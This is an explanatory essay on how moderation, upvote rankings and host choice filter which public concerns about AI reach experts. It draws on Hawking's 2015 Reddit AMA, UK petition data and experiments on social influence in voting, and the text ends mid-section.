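# How filtering decides which questions about AI risk reach experts and policymakers

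## How a concern about AI gets onto an agenda

Agenda-setting is deciding which matters a group will discuss, before anyone decides what to do about them. In AI policy it happens whenever a legislature holds a hearing, an agency opens a consultation or a well-known scientist agrees to take questions from the public. Many people have concerns about AI, meaning things they think could go wrong with it, whether or not they have ever put them as questions. Few of these concerns get through the filters between them and someone who can answer or act on them. A filter is any step that passes some concerns on and stops others, such as a vote, a moderator's decision, an invitation list or a summary.

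In July 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking invited questions on Reddit, chiefly about the benefits and dangers of AI. Over 9,000 arrived within a week, according to CNNMoney's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA*, and in October Reddit published answers to 11 of them, or about one in 800. Malay Mail (2015) counts 9,000 comments rather than questions, so the share of questions answered was probably a little higher. Readers voted for their favorites and Hawking chose which to answer. The moderators wrote in their introduction to Hawking's *Science AMA Series* (2015, reposted 2023) that with sessions this popular "there are never enough answers to go around". Each of the 11 answers was a slot, one of the limited places on an agenda, and the 11 chosen questions made up the slate.

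### Five steps from a worry to an answer

Before a concern can reach an agenda, somebody has to have it, and somebody has to submit it. It then has to get through moderation, in which a person or committee checks submissions against rules and removes or merges some. Next, it must rank high enough in a vote, or the person who holds it must be invited to speak. Last, someone has to put it to a person who can act, such as a minister, a regulator or the head of an AI company.

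Selection begins with which concerns people form in the first place. People worry about what comes readily to mind, and this salience can differ from how likely or harmful a thing is. News coverage adds to salience. Montgomery College's *Agenda Setting Theory* explains that audiences judge an issue more significant the more media attention it receives. A teacher of AI had noticed this effect in class and raised it in a question to Hawking, which *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints with his answer. The teacher describes a recurring "Terminator Conversation" with students and argues that the media overblow the danger, which really lies in complex code behaving unpredictably in unusual cases. Other concerns never form at all. For example, a job applicant rejected by a screening program may not know that the employer used one.

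Submitted questions are subject to self-selection, the skew that arises when people choose whether to take part. Some of the most popular early questions to Hawking came from professors, graduate students and others who had studied AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Got a question for Stephen Hawking*. Careful recruitment reduces the skew but doesn't remove it. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019) started with a pool that matched the population of Singapore but could not keep it representative throughout the study, though it did better than earlier studies that relied on volunteers. The paper cites technological barriers for groups such as the elderly.

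The fullest count for the later steps comes from outside AI. Any British citizen or UK resident can start a petition on Parliament's website. The government replies to petitions with 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers those with 100,000 for debate. In *E-petitions to the UK Parliament from 2011 to 2019*, Castel followed 116,846 petitions through this system. Moderators rejected 56.3% of them. About 1% reached 10,000 signatures, 180 petitions reached 100,000, and Parliament debated 152, roughly one in 770. These figures cover only petitions the site published, including the rejected ones, and many more drop out earlier. Between 2015 and 2019, about two thirds of the petition numbers the system generated never led to a published petition. The Petitions Committee told Castel the main reason was that petitions failed to collect five signatures. In 2025 UK Parliament gave a similar explanation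 to a petitioner who suspected a cover-up, in *E Petitions are supposed to be a way to raise alarm*.

The petition thresholds still apply. In April 2026 the UK Parliament's *Petitions* page listed 282 petitions with a government response and 52 that Parliament had debated. One current AI petition, Andy Bailey's *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons*, opened on 16 October 2026 and runs for six months. An early count showed 212 of the 10,000 signatures it needs for a government response.

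A series of steps can filter out most concerns even if no single step is severe. Suppose 1,000 people each have a different concern about AI. Half of them submit it, which leaves 500. Moderators approve four in five, which leaves 400. A quarter of those get enough votes for the organizers to see them, which leaves 100. The session chair gets through half of these before time runs out, so 50 concerns reach the panel, or one in twenty of the original 1,000.

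Differences between kinds of concern multiply in the same way, and this matters more for who gets heard. Suppose that 60% of 1,000 concerns about familiar harms and 40% of 1,000 concerns about obscure ones pass each of the four filters. After the first filter, 600 and 400 remain, then 360 and 160, then 216 and 64, and finally about 130 and 26. Two groups of equal size have ended up at about five to one, although no single filter favored familiar harms by more than 60 to 40. This result depends on every filter favoring the same group. A person with discretion can counteract the other filters, as the Petitions Committee sometimes does. Castel describes a petition on car insurance that the committee debated even though it stopped at 60,448 signatures and the government had already flatly refused it.

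### Agenda-setting as a form of power

Political scientists were writing about this kind of loss in the 1950s. In a presidential address to the American Political Science Association, E. E. Schattschneider observed that any modern society contains billions of potential conflicts and that only a few become significant. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, gave the reason in a phrase that later writers adopted, "organization is the mobilization of bias". He meant that any set of rules makes some disputes easy to raise and others hard, much as the rules of football permit some kinds of violence and penalize the rest. A sure way to stop a conflict from growing is to provide no arena for it. For example, a witness at a hearing on AI and economic competitiveness has little chance to talk about what chatbots do to children, even if no one forbids the subject.

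In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized colleagues who measured power by looking at who won recorded decisions. They argued that a person or group, A, also exercises power by shaping values and procedures so that the public considers only issues "comparatively innocuous to A" (quoted at length in Salt Lake Community College's *The Nature of Political Power*). They noted that when this works best, an observer cannot trace it to a decision on any specific issue.

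Bachrach and Baratz's follow-up, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), named the practice nondecision-making. It cites a study of "Springdale", a small town where rural values dominated, few leaders were professionals, and the town settled its business by unanimous vote. School administrators there had serious grievances but kept quiet because they expected to lose. In terms of the five steps, they had a concern but never submitted it, so nobody rejected it and no record of submissions would show it.

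Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of a nondecision fails to separate outcomes that someone covertly arranged from those that follow from a general bias in the rules. The objection is fair, and it applies to AI consultations, where a vote can eliminate a minority's concern without anyone intending it. Bachrach and Baratz had anticipated a different complaint, that nobody can observe a nonevent, and replied that an observer can still find the grievance and the rules that suppress it. This is often easier in an AI consultation than in a small town. If the organizers publish every submission, anyone can compare the submissions with the slate and count what was dropped, without a theory about motives. But the count starts only at submission, so it misses people like the Springdale administrators.

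### Three standards for a fair slate

People who call a slate biased mean that it departs from some standard, but two people who make the same complaint about an AI hearing may have different standards in mind. Three standards come up often.

- Under the **majority standard**, a slate should cover the concerns that the most people share.
- Under the **proportional standard**, it should divide the slots among concerns in proportion to the groups that hold them, so that a tenth of the people get about a tenth of the slots.
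- Under the **stakes standard**, it should favor concerns with the greatest expected harm (probability multiplied by damage), or those where an answer would most help the decision at hand.

A made-up case shows how far the number of people worried about a risk can diverge from its expected harm. An expert panel will take ten questions from an audience of 100. Sixty people worry most about losing their jobs to AI, 30 about scams that use cloned voices, and ten about AI helping someone to make a dangerous pathogen. Each group has sent in plenty of questions and votes only for its own. Suppose assessors give job losses a 40% chance of doing 10 units of damage, the scams a 100% chance of doing 2, and the pathogen a 1% chance of doing 1,400. The expected harms are then 4, 2 and 14. Dividing the ten slots in proportion to expected harm would give two to job losses, one to scams and seven to the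 pathogen.

| Questions on jobs / scams / pathogens | Majority standard | Proportional standard | Stakes standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 / 0 | passes | fails | fails |
| 6 / 3 / 1 | fails | passes | fails |
| 2 / 1 / 7 | fails | fails | passes |

Ranking by votes alone produces the top row, because every question on jobs has 60 supporters and no other question has more than 30. The bottom row depends on an estimate that experts could easily dispute. If the chance of the pathogen is 0.1% instead of 1%, its expected harm drops to 1.4 and it falls from first place to last. Usefulness can change the order again, because a panel of labor officials could act on jobs but do very little about pathogens, whatever the expected harm.

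Researchers who study voting rules for choosing several winners at once make similar distinctions. *An Experimental Comparison of Multiwinner Voting Rules on Approval Elections* (2024) lists three goals: reflecting voters' preferences in proportion, covering the opinions of as many voters as possible, and finding the objectively best candidates. An example in *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (2017) shows how the first two differ. There are three places and 100 voters, of whom 66 approve of candidates a, b and c, 33 approve only of d, and one approves only of e. Electing the candidates with the most approvals gives a, b and c, and leaves 34 voters without anyone they approve of. A proportional choice takes two of a, b and c, and adds d. Covering every voter requires d, e and only one of a, b and c, which gives the single voter as many places as the 66. Either of these last two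 slates could be called representative. Theorists have also written exact rules for proportionality. One is justified representation, which *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) describes as guaranteeing at least one of the top places to every large enough group with a shared preference.

The disagreement also appears beyond small examples. *An Experimental Comparison of Multiwinner Voting Rules on Approval Elections* compared the winners under different rules, and the rule that counts approvals and the rule that covers the most voters were among those that differed most. Proportional rules fell between them, often closer to the rule that counts approvals.

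The stakes standard fits this scheme less well, because ballots may contain no information about harm. *Selecting Interlacing Committees* (2025) measures excellence by the total number of approvals. That makes sense when the voters are experts judging quality, which is the case *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* describes. When the voters are whoever visited a website, the total measures how many participants share a concern but gives little evidence of whether they are right to worry.

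### What filtering is good for

Some filtering is necessary under any of these standards, because 9,000 questions at two minutes each would take 300 hours. If an organizer declines to choose, the questions that come first or that people push hardest get through, which is probably a worse filter.

Moderation also improves what gets through. Duplicates were the largest group of rejected UK petitions, at 52.3%, and rejecting a duplicate doesn't necessarily silence anyone, since the first petition stays open. Counting those duplicates as heard, about 73% of the published petitions had their request before the public, against the 44% that moderators accepted. On 25 June 2016, two days after the Brexit referendum, the site published 2,540 petitions and moderators rejected 2,330, overwhelmingly as repeats. The Petitions Committee says moderators reject repeats because they split a cause's support.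 If the 60 people worried about jobs each voted for only one of ten near-identical questions and split evenly, each question would get six votes, and any question about scams with seven would beat them all. Repeats also waste slots, a point that *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) makes about choosing opinions for a discussion, where the set has to stay small.

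*The Petitions Committee is a vital reminder of the democratic mandates*, a PoliticsHome article by the committee's chair, gives individual cases and matters outside the responsibility of Parliament or government as examples of material that does not belong. A quarter of the rejections in Castel's data were for requests outside that remit, and moderators often directed the petitioner to a local council that could help. A further 17.7% were for petitions that asked for no clear action. The committee also keeps defamatory, offensive and extreme material off the site.

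Moderators make mistakes. Castel found petitions filed under the wrong heading, and some that moderators should have rejected but the government answered. Moderators also have to judge whether petitions are similar enough to merge. They rejected a petition to make drivers stop after running over a cat because another was already open, though the open petition would also have required the driver to help the animal or trace its owner. Readers can judge whether the two were the same because the site gives the reason for the rejection and points to the open petition. It did so for only 6.7% of duplicates before Parliament set up a dedicated committee in 2015, and for 99.9% afterwards. Parliament releases no data on petitions that disappear before publication, so outsiders can't check those.

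## Experiments on what upvoting does to a ranking

Once moderators have removed duplicates and unsuitable submissions, votes often decide which of the remaining questions an expert will see. Popularity ranking orders questions by votes, so that people see or answer the top ones first. It would be a good measure of what voters want to know if everyone read all the questions and voted without knowing what others thought. On most sites, though, voters can see the running totals and start reading at the top of the page. Seeing how others voted can change a person's vote, which is called social influence bias. A question can also get extra votes because it is higher on the page, which is called position bias.

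Researchers have run several large experiments on these biases since 2004. The main ones used songs, news posts and comments, so their results may not fully apply to questions for experts.

### How Reddit turns votes into an order

Reddit, the site where Hawking took questions, published much of its code until 2017. Its "hot" formula ranks posts by votes and newness together. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, the score is:

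hot = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + t / 45,000

Here t is the number of seconds between a fixed moment in December 2005 and the time of posting, so newer posts start higher. A post with 10 net votes ties with a post that has 100 net votes and is 12.5 hours (45,000 seconds) older. Because of the logarithm, the first votes raise a post far more than later ones. Going from one net vote to two lifts a post as much as posting it 3 hours and 46 minutes later, while going from 100 to 101 lifts it as much as posting it about three minutes later.

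Questions in a Reddit question session are comments under a post, and Reddit's default order for comments is "best". It treats the votes so far as a sample of the votes a comment would get if everyone voted, and ranks comments by a cautious estimate of the share that would be upvotes. This estimate is the lower end of a Wilson confidence interval, a standard range for an uncertain proportion:

best = (p + z²/2n − z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

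In this formula p is the share of upvotes, n is the number of votes, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A question with 9 upvotes out of 10 scores (0.900 + 0.192 − 0.267) / 1.384, or about 0.60. A question with 80 out of 100 scores (0.800 + 0.019 − 0.081) / 1.038, or about 0.71. The second question ranks higher although a smaller share of its voters upvoted it, and it may have more votes only because it has been on the page longer. Reddit's code used a confidence level of about 80%, which brings the scores closer together, at 0.72 and 0.74, but doesn't change the order.

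The caution makes sense statistically, because ten votes are weak evidence. But in a two-hour session, a good late question may never collect enough votes to rank highly under this formula. A single early downvote can also lower a question's score sharply. At 95% confidence, a question with 10 upvotes out of 10 would score 0.72, narrowly beating the question with 80 out of 100. If one of those ten votes were a downvote, the score would drop to 0.60.

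### Eight copies of one music market

A ranking normally happens only once, so nobody can tell how much of an item's success was luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this by running the same market several times at once. They built a website with 48 songs by little-known bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a site popular with American teenagers. Participants chose a song, listened to it, rated it from one to five stars and could then download it. About a fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. In each of two experiments, the site assigned the others at random to eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where they also saw how often people in their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

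In the first of two experiments, each participant saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, much like a list of upvoted questions.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than among people who saw no counts. The hits also differed between worlds. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the group without counts. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by that group's choices. The best songs by this measure never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

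Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second experiment, with the sorted list. This comparison is weaker than the ones within each experiment because the participants differed. In the first experiment 36% were female, compared with 74% in the second, though Salganik and colleagues doubted that this had much effect. Sorting the list both made the counts more noticeable and gave popular songs better positions, so the experiment doesn't show which change had the larger effect.

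In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated the original experiment with 2,930 people whose ages, tastes and behavior differed from those of the first participants, and found similar effects. In *Leading the Herd astray*, they inverted the popularity figures for 12,207 participants. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though this did not happen for the market as a whole.

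Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalyzed the original data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*. They split each choice into two steps, whether to listen to a song and whether to download it. The download counts affected only the first step. If questions work the same way, vote totals mainly affect which ones people read, and readers then judge for themselves. A question at the bottom of a long list would still get few votes, because few people would get far enough to judge it.

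### Random votes on a news site

The music experiments showed that counts matter, but they did not show how much a single vote can do. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested this on a news site whose users could vote comments up or down. The experiment ran from December 2010 to May 2011 and covered 101,281 comments. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments received an automatic upvote as soon as they appeared, 1,942 received a downvote, and the other 95,290 received neither. Users, who did not know about the experiment, then cast 308,515 votes on the comments.

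The false upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised final ratings by 25% on average. MIT News reports that these comments were also 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. The site sorted comments by recency rather than score, so the extra vote did not move a comment up the page. The result is therefore good evidence of social influence bias, separate from any effect of a comment's position.

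Comments given a false downvote attracted more downvotes, but they attracted even more upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting an unfair rating. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, these comments' final ratings were slightly higher than those of untouched comments, but the difference was not statistically significant. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind the music market, suggested to MIT News that a generally positive mood on the site might explain why false upvotes and false downvotes had different effects.

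The false votes could have worked by changing who voted or by changing what people thought. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the same users appeared many times in the data, so he and his coauthors could compare those users' votes on comments with and without a false vote. Both kinds of false vote drew attention and brought in more voters. The researchers found little sign that false votes attracted a different kind of voter, but the share of upvotes within groups of users changed. They concluded that changed opinions were at least a significant part of the effect.

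The effect also depended on the subject. MIT News reports that upvotes led to more upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about economics, IT or general news. The experiment did not establish why. Questions about AI policy could fit under either politics or IT, so it is hard to say whether they would show the effect.

### Random votes on Reddit

Reddit places higher-scoring items in better positions, so an early vote there can have both effects at once. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports two experiments run on the live site between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes a program picked a new post and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, after a random delay of up to an hour. A second program did the same with comments. Four days later the researchers recorded the final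 scores and subtracted their own votes. They collected 93,019 posts. The paper reports a total of 128,316 comments, but the sizes it lists for the three comment groups add up to 96,486.

| Experiment | Average effect of one early upvote | Average effect of one early downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site | 25% higher | no significant change |
| Posts on Reddit | 11% higher | 5% lower |
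| Comments on Reddit | no significant change | 37% lower |

An extra upvote most increased a post's chance of reaching a very high score. Posts that received one were 7.9% more likely than untouched posts to reach a score of 1,000, and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. An ordinary post gained little, and half of all posts ended with a score of 2 or less. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier report on the same posts, found that the upvote left the median score at 2, while a downvote lowered it to 1. Among the 500 subreddits (topic forums) with the most posts, only 22% showed a significant effect of upvotes and 21.6% of downvotes.

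The result for comments is the most relevant to question sessions, and it is the opposite of what happened on the news site. One upvote did not significantly raise the average final score, although tests that compared the whole range of scores did find a difference. One downvote cut the average by more than a third and made a high score 46.6% less likely. Glenski and Weninger think the layout probably explains this. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so in a large thread a single downvote may be enough to hide a comment, and people can't correct an unfair vote on a comment they don't see. The researchers did not record each comment's position on the page, so they could not check this explanation. The effect of a vote on a comment also faded when the vote came half an hour or an hour after the comment was posted.

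Voters are unreliable judges of how much other people's votes affect their own. Reddit users in a survey that Glenski and Weninger cite said the effect was small.

### Separating influence from position

Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, tried to measure the two biases separately without an experiment. They used voting records from three Stack Exchange sites, where people answer each other's questions about English, mathematics and computers. These sites rank answers by votes, so an answer with many early votes also has a good position, and it may have both because it is a good answer. An ordinary regression can't separate the effects of early votes, position and quality.

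Their solution was an instrumental variable, something that affects the outcome only by changing the suspected cause. Their instruments were how soon an answer was posted and whether it came first, second or later. Early answers have more time to collect votes and climb the page, whatever their quality. The researchers then looked at how much these early advantages affected later votes.

Both biases were real, but ordinary regression overestimated the effect of early votes by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.3, because it attributed to them popularity that good answers would have earned anyway. It also underestimated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9. On the English site, for example, the corrected estimate was 0.44 rather than 0.80 for early votes, and 0.40 rather than 0.22 for position. Votes and positions are measured in different units, so these figures don't show which bias is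 stronger. Dev and colleagues cite an experiment by Hogg and Lerman in which displayed votes affected popularity about half as much as position did.

The method assumes that quick answers are no better or worse than slow ones, but experts may well answer faster. The researchers adjusted for each answerer's past reputation, but they acknowledged that reputation is an imperfect measure of expertise. They also found a third bias, toward users with gold badges, the rarest award on these sites. Gold badges raised the votes on a user's answers, and the effect was twice as large on the English site as on the mathematics site. A question from a well-known professor could gain votes in the same way if voters can see who asked it.

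These findings suggest fairly simple changes to a voting page. A site can hide the totals until a person has voted, delay voting until most submissions are in, or show each voter the submissions in a different random order. Glenski and Weninger describe work by Lerman and Hogg in which random order gave the least biased ratings but also showed people a lot of uninteresting material.

Organizers could also correct the vote totals afterwards. The Chinese Voting Process (2016) used the sequence of votes to estimate how much earlier votes influenced each later one, but it could not correct for position bias at the same time. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) aims to correct for both effects at once in votes on how helpful a response is. A question session could use methods like these only if its software recorded when each vote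 arrived.

### How a small lead can last

A Pólya urn is a simple mathematical model of a self-reinforcing lead. Suppose two questions are equally good, but one starts with two votes and the other with one. Each new voter picks a question with probability equal to its current share of the votes. The first new vote goes to the leader with probability 2/3, making the score 3 to 1. Otherwise, the score becomes 2 to 2.

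After n new votes, the probability that the leader has received exactly k of them is 2(k + 1) / [(n + 1)(n + 2)]. As voting continues, the leader's share x settles to a value that differs from run to run, with probability density 2x between 0 and 1. This share is below one half with probability (1/2)², or 0.25, so the question that started one vote ahead ends ahead with probability 0.75, even though it is no better than the other. If both questions begin with one vote, every final split is equally likely, and half the time one question ends with more than three times as many votes as the other.

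Early votes influence real voters less than they do in the urn model, because people have their own opinions and real questions differ in quality. In the model, the question that starts with two votes ends with twice as many as its rival on average. In the field experiments, one extra upvote raised average scores by 25% at most.

Whether independent opinions eventually wash out an early error depends on who follows the crowd. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, studied this mathematically for ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Each person in their model has a private rating r but gives a mixture of r and the average on display. The weight on the displayed average, λ, can differ from person to person. With enough raters, the displayed average settles at:

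true average − Cov(λ, r) / (1 − average λ)

The covariance, Cov(λ, r), measures whether people with higher private ratings also follow the crowd more. If the two are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the error disappears. Otherwise, some error remains no matter how many people rate. Suppose half of the raters would give 1 and ignore the displayed average, while the other half would give 0.5 but move their ratings halfway toward it. The true average is 0.75, but the displayed average settles at about 0.83.

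In a second version of the model, λ also depends on how far the displayed average is from a person's own view. When opinion is polarized, the average can then settle at either of two values that are far apart, and a few early raters can decide which. When Kontalexi and colleagues simulated the same 10,000 raters in different random orders, the average settled at one value in some runs and at the other in the rest. This result is theoretical and concerns average ratings instead of upvote totals, but it gives a reason to worry more about early votes on questions that divide people sharply.

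### The dispute over karma

Some forums deliberately give certain voters more weight. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where people often discuss risks from AI, users earn points called karma when others upvote their writing, and those with more karma can cast stronger votes. In *Revisiting the karma system* (May 2022), a user called Arepo argued that this worsens groupthink because the most active users, who tend to be the most committed to the community's existing beliefs, also get the most influence over what everyone else sees. Arepo had written fewer than a dozen top-level posts and already had a vote worth five points, close to six, or three to six times a beginner's strong vote.

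Stefan Schubert replied that he would prefer an even bigger difference, because he found the views of the best-informed users much more informative. He agreed that the system rewarded quantity too much. Guy Raveh objected that being active on a forum for a long time may show that someone knows what its other members believe, but is a poor sign that they know about the world. Arepo added that expertise in one subject doesn't carry over to another. Schubert answered that many posts are general and that users with strong votes probably stay out of subjects they don't know.

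Commenters in Arepo's thread also discussed downvotes. MichaelStJules complained that a single user with enough karma could anonymously downvote a new post off the front page. Habryka, who had looked at usage data from LessWrong, a related forum, said this was rarely a problem there because many of the most active voters used a page that lists all posts. Posts with negative karma there even drew slightly more attention than posts with low karma. MichaelStJules wondered whether readers of the Effective Altruism Forum used that page as much, and Arepo rarely looked beyond the front page.

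Suppose that, in the urn model, two equally good posts start with one point each, and the first reader gives one of them a strong upvote worth six. If each later vote adds one point and goes to a post with probability equal to its current share of the points, the upvoted post ends ahead with a probability of more than 99%. This exaggerates the effect on real readers for the same reasons as before, but it shows that extra weight matters most in early votes. Schubert's defense is strongest if voters with extra weight know the subject and judge independently. Linch, another user, proposed comparing rankings with and without the weights, but noted that it would be hard to know which ranking was right.

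Charles He suggested giving more weight to upvotes from people who don't usually support the same author. Ranking rules that guarantee places to large enough groups address the same problem more directly.

### From songs and comments to questions for experts

*How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (2018) gives the usual argument for popularity rankings, which is that good items become popular early and their popularity then helps others find them. Evidence from the music market supports this at the extremes, since the best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded. An organizer with 200 questions can therefore reasonably use votes to drop those that almost nobody wants answered. Votes are much less reliable for choosing among the decent ones. Dev and colleagues cite a test in which people picked one image from each of 400 pairs without seeing the images' Reddit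 scores, and the scores predicted their choices poorly. They also cite a finding that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the site's most popular links the first time someone submitted them.

This weakness matters more when the number of slots is fixed. The drafting of the EU code for general-purpose AI, for example, used a rule that took the ten most upvoted questions on the voting tool Slido. Under such a rule, a few early votes can bias a question's total just enough to decide whether it comes tenth and gets an answer or comes eleventh and gets none.

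Several features of question sessions could make the biases larger or smaller than in the experiments. A session may last only an hour and draw a few dozen voters, which leaves less time for a good late question to catch up. Some voting tools have no downvotes, which stops voters from burying a question but also from correcting an inflated total. But a question takes seconds to read, while a song takes minutes to hear, so voters can get through more of the list before they choose. People who badly want an answer to their own question may also pay less attention to the totals. The existing experiments are not enough to determine the net effect.

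The totals also reflect only the people who vote. Glenski and colleagues estimated, but did not directly measure, that about 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors voted on what they viewed. Randomizing the order or hiding the totals does not add the concerns of people who don't vote.

Finally, the experimenters assigned their votes at random, so every kind of post or comment had the same chance of a head start. Real first votes come from whoever is online when voting opens. If a consultation opens in the morning in Brussels, people in California are asleep, while an organized group can have its members ready to vote. In that case, the same groups' concerns get the head start session after session.

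## Two Reddit question sessions about AI, in 2015 and 2025

Reddit users call a session like Hawking's an "Ask Me Anything", or AMA. The host can choose which questions to answer. Hawking announced in advance that his subject would be AI, and he took more than two months to answer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, held an AMA on August 8, 2025, the day after it launched its GPT-5 model. Its users came to complain about a change the company had made the day before, and OpenAI promised during the session to reverse it.

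### Who chose Hawking's questions

Hawking's AMA was part of #maketechhuman, a campaign about technology and society by the telecoms company Nokia and WIRED magazine. According to PR Newswire's *Stephen Hawking Answers Questions About The Future Of Technology* (2015), the campaign had begun in March with an AMA by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. In January, Hawking had signed an open letter about the risks of AI. On the day his AMA opened, he and other scientists presented a second letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons.

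The session took place on r/science, a Reddit forum with volunteer moderators and strict rules. LSE's *Why science communicators should mourn the loss of Reddit's Ask Me Anything* (2018) explains that users there can display scientific credentials that moderators have verified next to their names, so voters can see which questions come from scientists.

Users could submit questions from 8 a.m. Eastern time on July 27 until 8 a.m. on August 4. No earlier AMA had stayed open that long, according to Carly Okyle of Entrepreneur. Within about a day, The Christian Science Monitor counted nearly 5,000 questions and comments, more than half of the final total. Questions posted later in the week therefore had to compete with thousands that were already there.

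Accounts of how the 11 questions were picked out differ:

- The moderators' notice, which they reprinted above Hawking's answers, asked users to vote for their favorites and said that Hawking would select the ones he felt he could answer.
- The Christian Science Monitor expected the questions with the most votes to reach him.
- The Mary Sue's *Stephen Hawking’s Reddit AMA to Focus on Artificial Intelligence* gave the moderators a larger part, gathering the upvoted questions and presenting them to him.
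- The Independent's *Stephen Hawking says 'women are the most intriguing mystery' in Reddit AMA* reported that he answered some of the most upvoted questions.
- PR Newswire and UPI (2015) had Hawking choosing the questions and did not mention votes.

These accounts are compatible if the moderators sent Hawking a list of popular questions and he picked from it. The votes would then have decided which questions he saw, but they were only advisory if he read the thread himself. None of the accounts gives the vote totals of the questions he answered or the length of any list. Posting late did not rule a question out, since one he answered begins "I'm rather late to the question-asking party".

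Hawking's illness limited him to writing about 15 words a minute, and UPI reports that his replies took weeks of his free time. In October the moderators pasted each question and answer into a new thread. They allowed follow-up comments under the answers but removed all other top-level comments, so nobody could start a new subject there.

### What Hawking answered

Tegmark reprinted the six questions about AI. Press coverage quotes four personal ones, and Sartirana (2015), in *Months in the making, Stephen Hawking’s AMA is Unveiled on Reddit*, mentions a fifth, which brings the total to 11. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

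| Subject | Answers | What people asked |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people) | 5 | Whether fear of "evil AI" is naive; whether the danger is near or distant; whether AI can surpass its creators; whether it would have a drive to survive; what it would be "interested" in doing |
| Jobs and inequality | 1 | Whether automation will cause mass unemployment |
| Misuse of AI by people | 0 | |
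| Personal trivia | 5 | The most intriguing mystery; a favorite song; a favorite film; something funny online; whether he remembered watching *Wayne's World 2* in a video store |

Trivia seems to have taken nearly half of the slots in a session about AI, but the answers to it were short. The four personal answers that the press quoted come to 34 words, while the six answers on AI come to nearly 550. If Hawking's time was the real limit, the trivia displaced very little.

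The concentration on superintelligence is harder to dismiss, since five of the six AI questions are about it, and they account for almost nine tenths of the words in the AI answers. Two of the five overlap, as both ask whether an AI would share the drives that evolution gave to living things. After an opening sentence, Hawking's answer to the second repeats his answer to the first verbatim.

Hawking's publicity probably contributed to this. Four of the six questions refer to his letter, his warnings or his fear of AI, so the people asking were responding to concerns he had already raised. But the Christian Science Monitor reported that many participants doubted AI was a threat, and several of the questions he answered express such doubts.

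Some questions raised concerns that the answers did not address, which a count of questions by subject would not show. A recent graduate in AI mentioned ethical problems with how quickly machines could learn people's features and behavior and identify them, then asked whether Hawking was warning about current developments or the distant future. Hawking replied "The latter" and did not discuss identification. The teacher who brought up the "Terminator Conversation" was worried about unpredictable code but received an answer about a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals.

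Hawking's answers left out other concerns of the time. He didn't mention autonomous weapons, although he had signed a letter about them that came out the day the session opened. He also didn't discuss discriminatory software, the criminal use of AI, or regulation, which some participants had asked about in the first day or so. Without the vote totals, it is impossible to tell whether voters or Hawking passed over these subjects.

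News coverage then narrowed the selection further. World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015) took its headline from the only answer on jobs, in which Hawking said technology seemed to be driving inequality. The Independent's headline was about his answer that women were the most intriguing mystery. Someone who saw only the headlines could have missed that the session was mostly about superintelligence.

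### Which questions hosts answer

Other hosts answer a much larger share of their questions. *Want Answers?* (Danish, Dahiya and Talukdar, 2015) covers the 50 most upvoted AMAs in each of four groups: actors, authors, directors and politicians. The hosts answered 10.2% of 118,216 questions. Actors had the lowest rate, at 5.2%, still about 40 times Hawking's. The comparison is rough because the researchers left out replies to other comments and anything posted after the host's last answer.

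They then tested what helped a question get an answer. When comparing a random answered question with a random unanswered one, a model using only how early each was posted ranked the answered one higher 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model using only how similar each was to earlier questions scored 66%, because hosts preferred questions that nobody had asked yet. Length and politeness made almost no difference.

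The subject of a question also mattered. Politicians answered 31.5% of one group of questions about campaign money but only 2.4% of a group about wages, taxes and jobs, compared with 13.8% overall. A program had sorted the questions into hundreds of groups, and Danish and colleagues picked these for their very high and low rates, so chance probably exaggerates the difference. Still, a host can easily avoid a subject when nobody expects every question to be answered.

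For *A Study of Question Effectiveness Using Reddit "Ask Me Anything" Threads* (2018), Arumae, Qi and Liu collected 420,219 one-sentence questions from 2009 to 2016. They report that hosts answered about 26%, but this is an average of the yearly rates. Hosts answered about 21% of all the questions combined.

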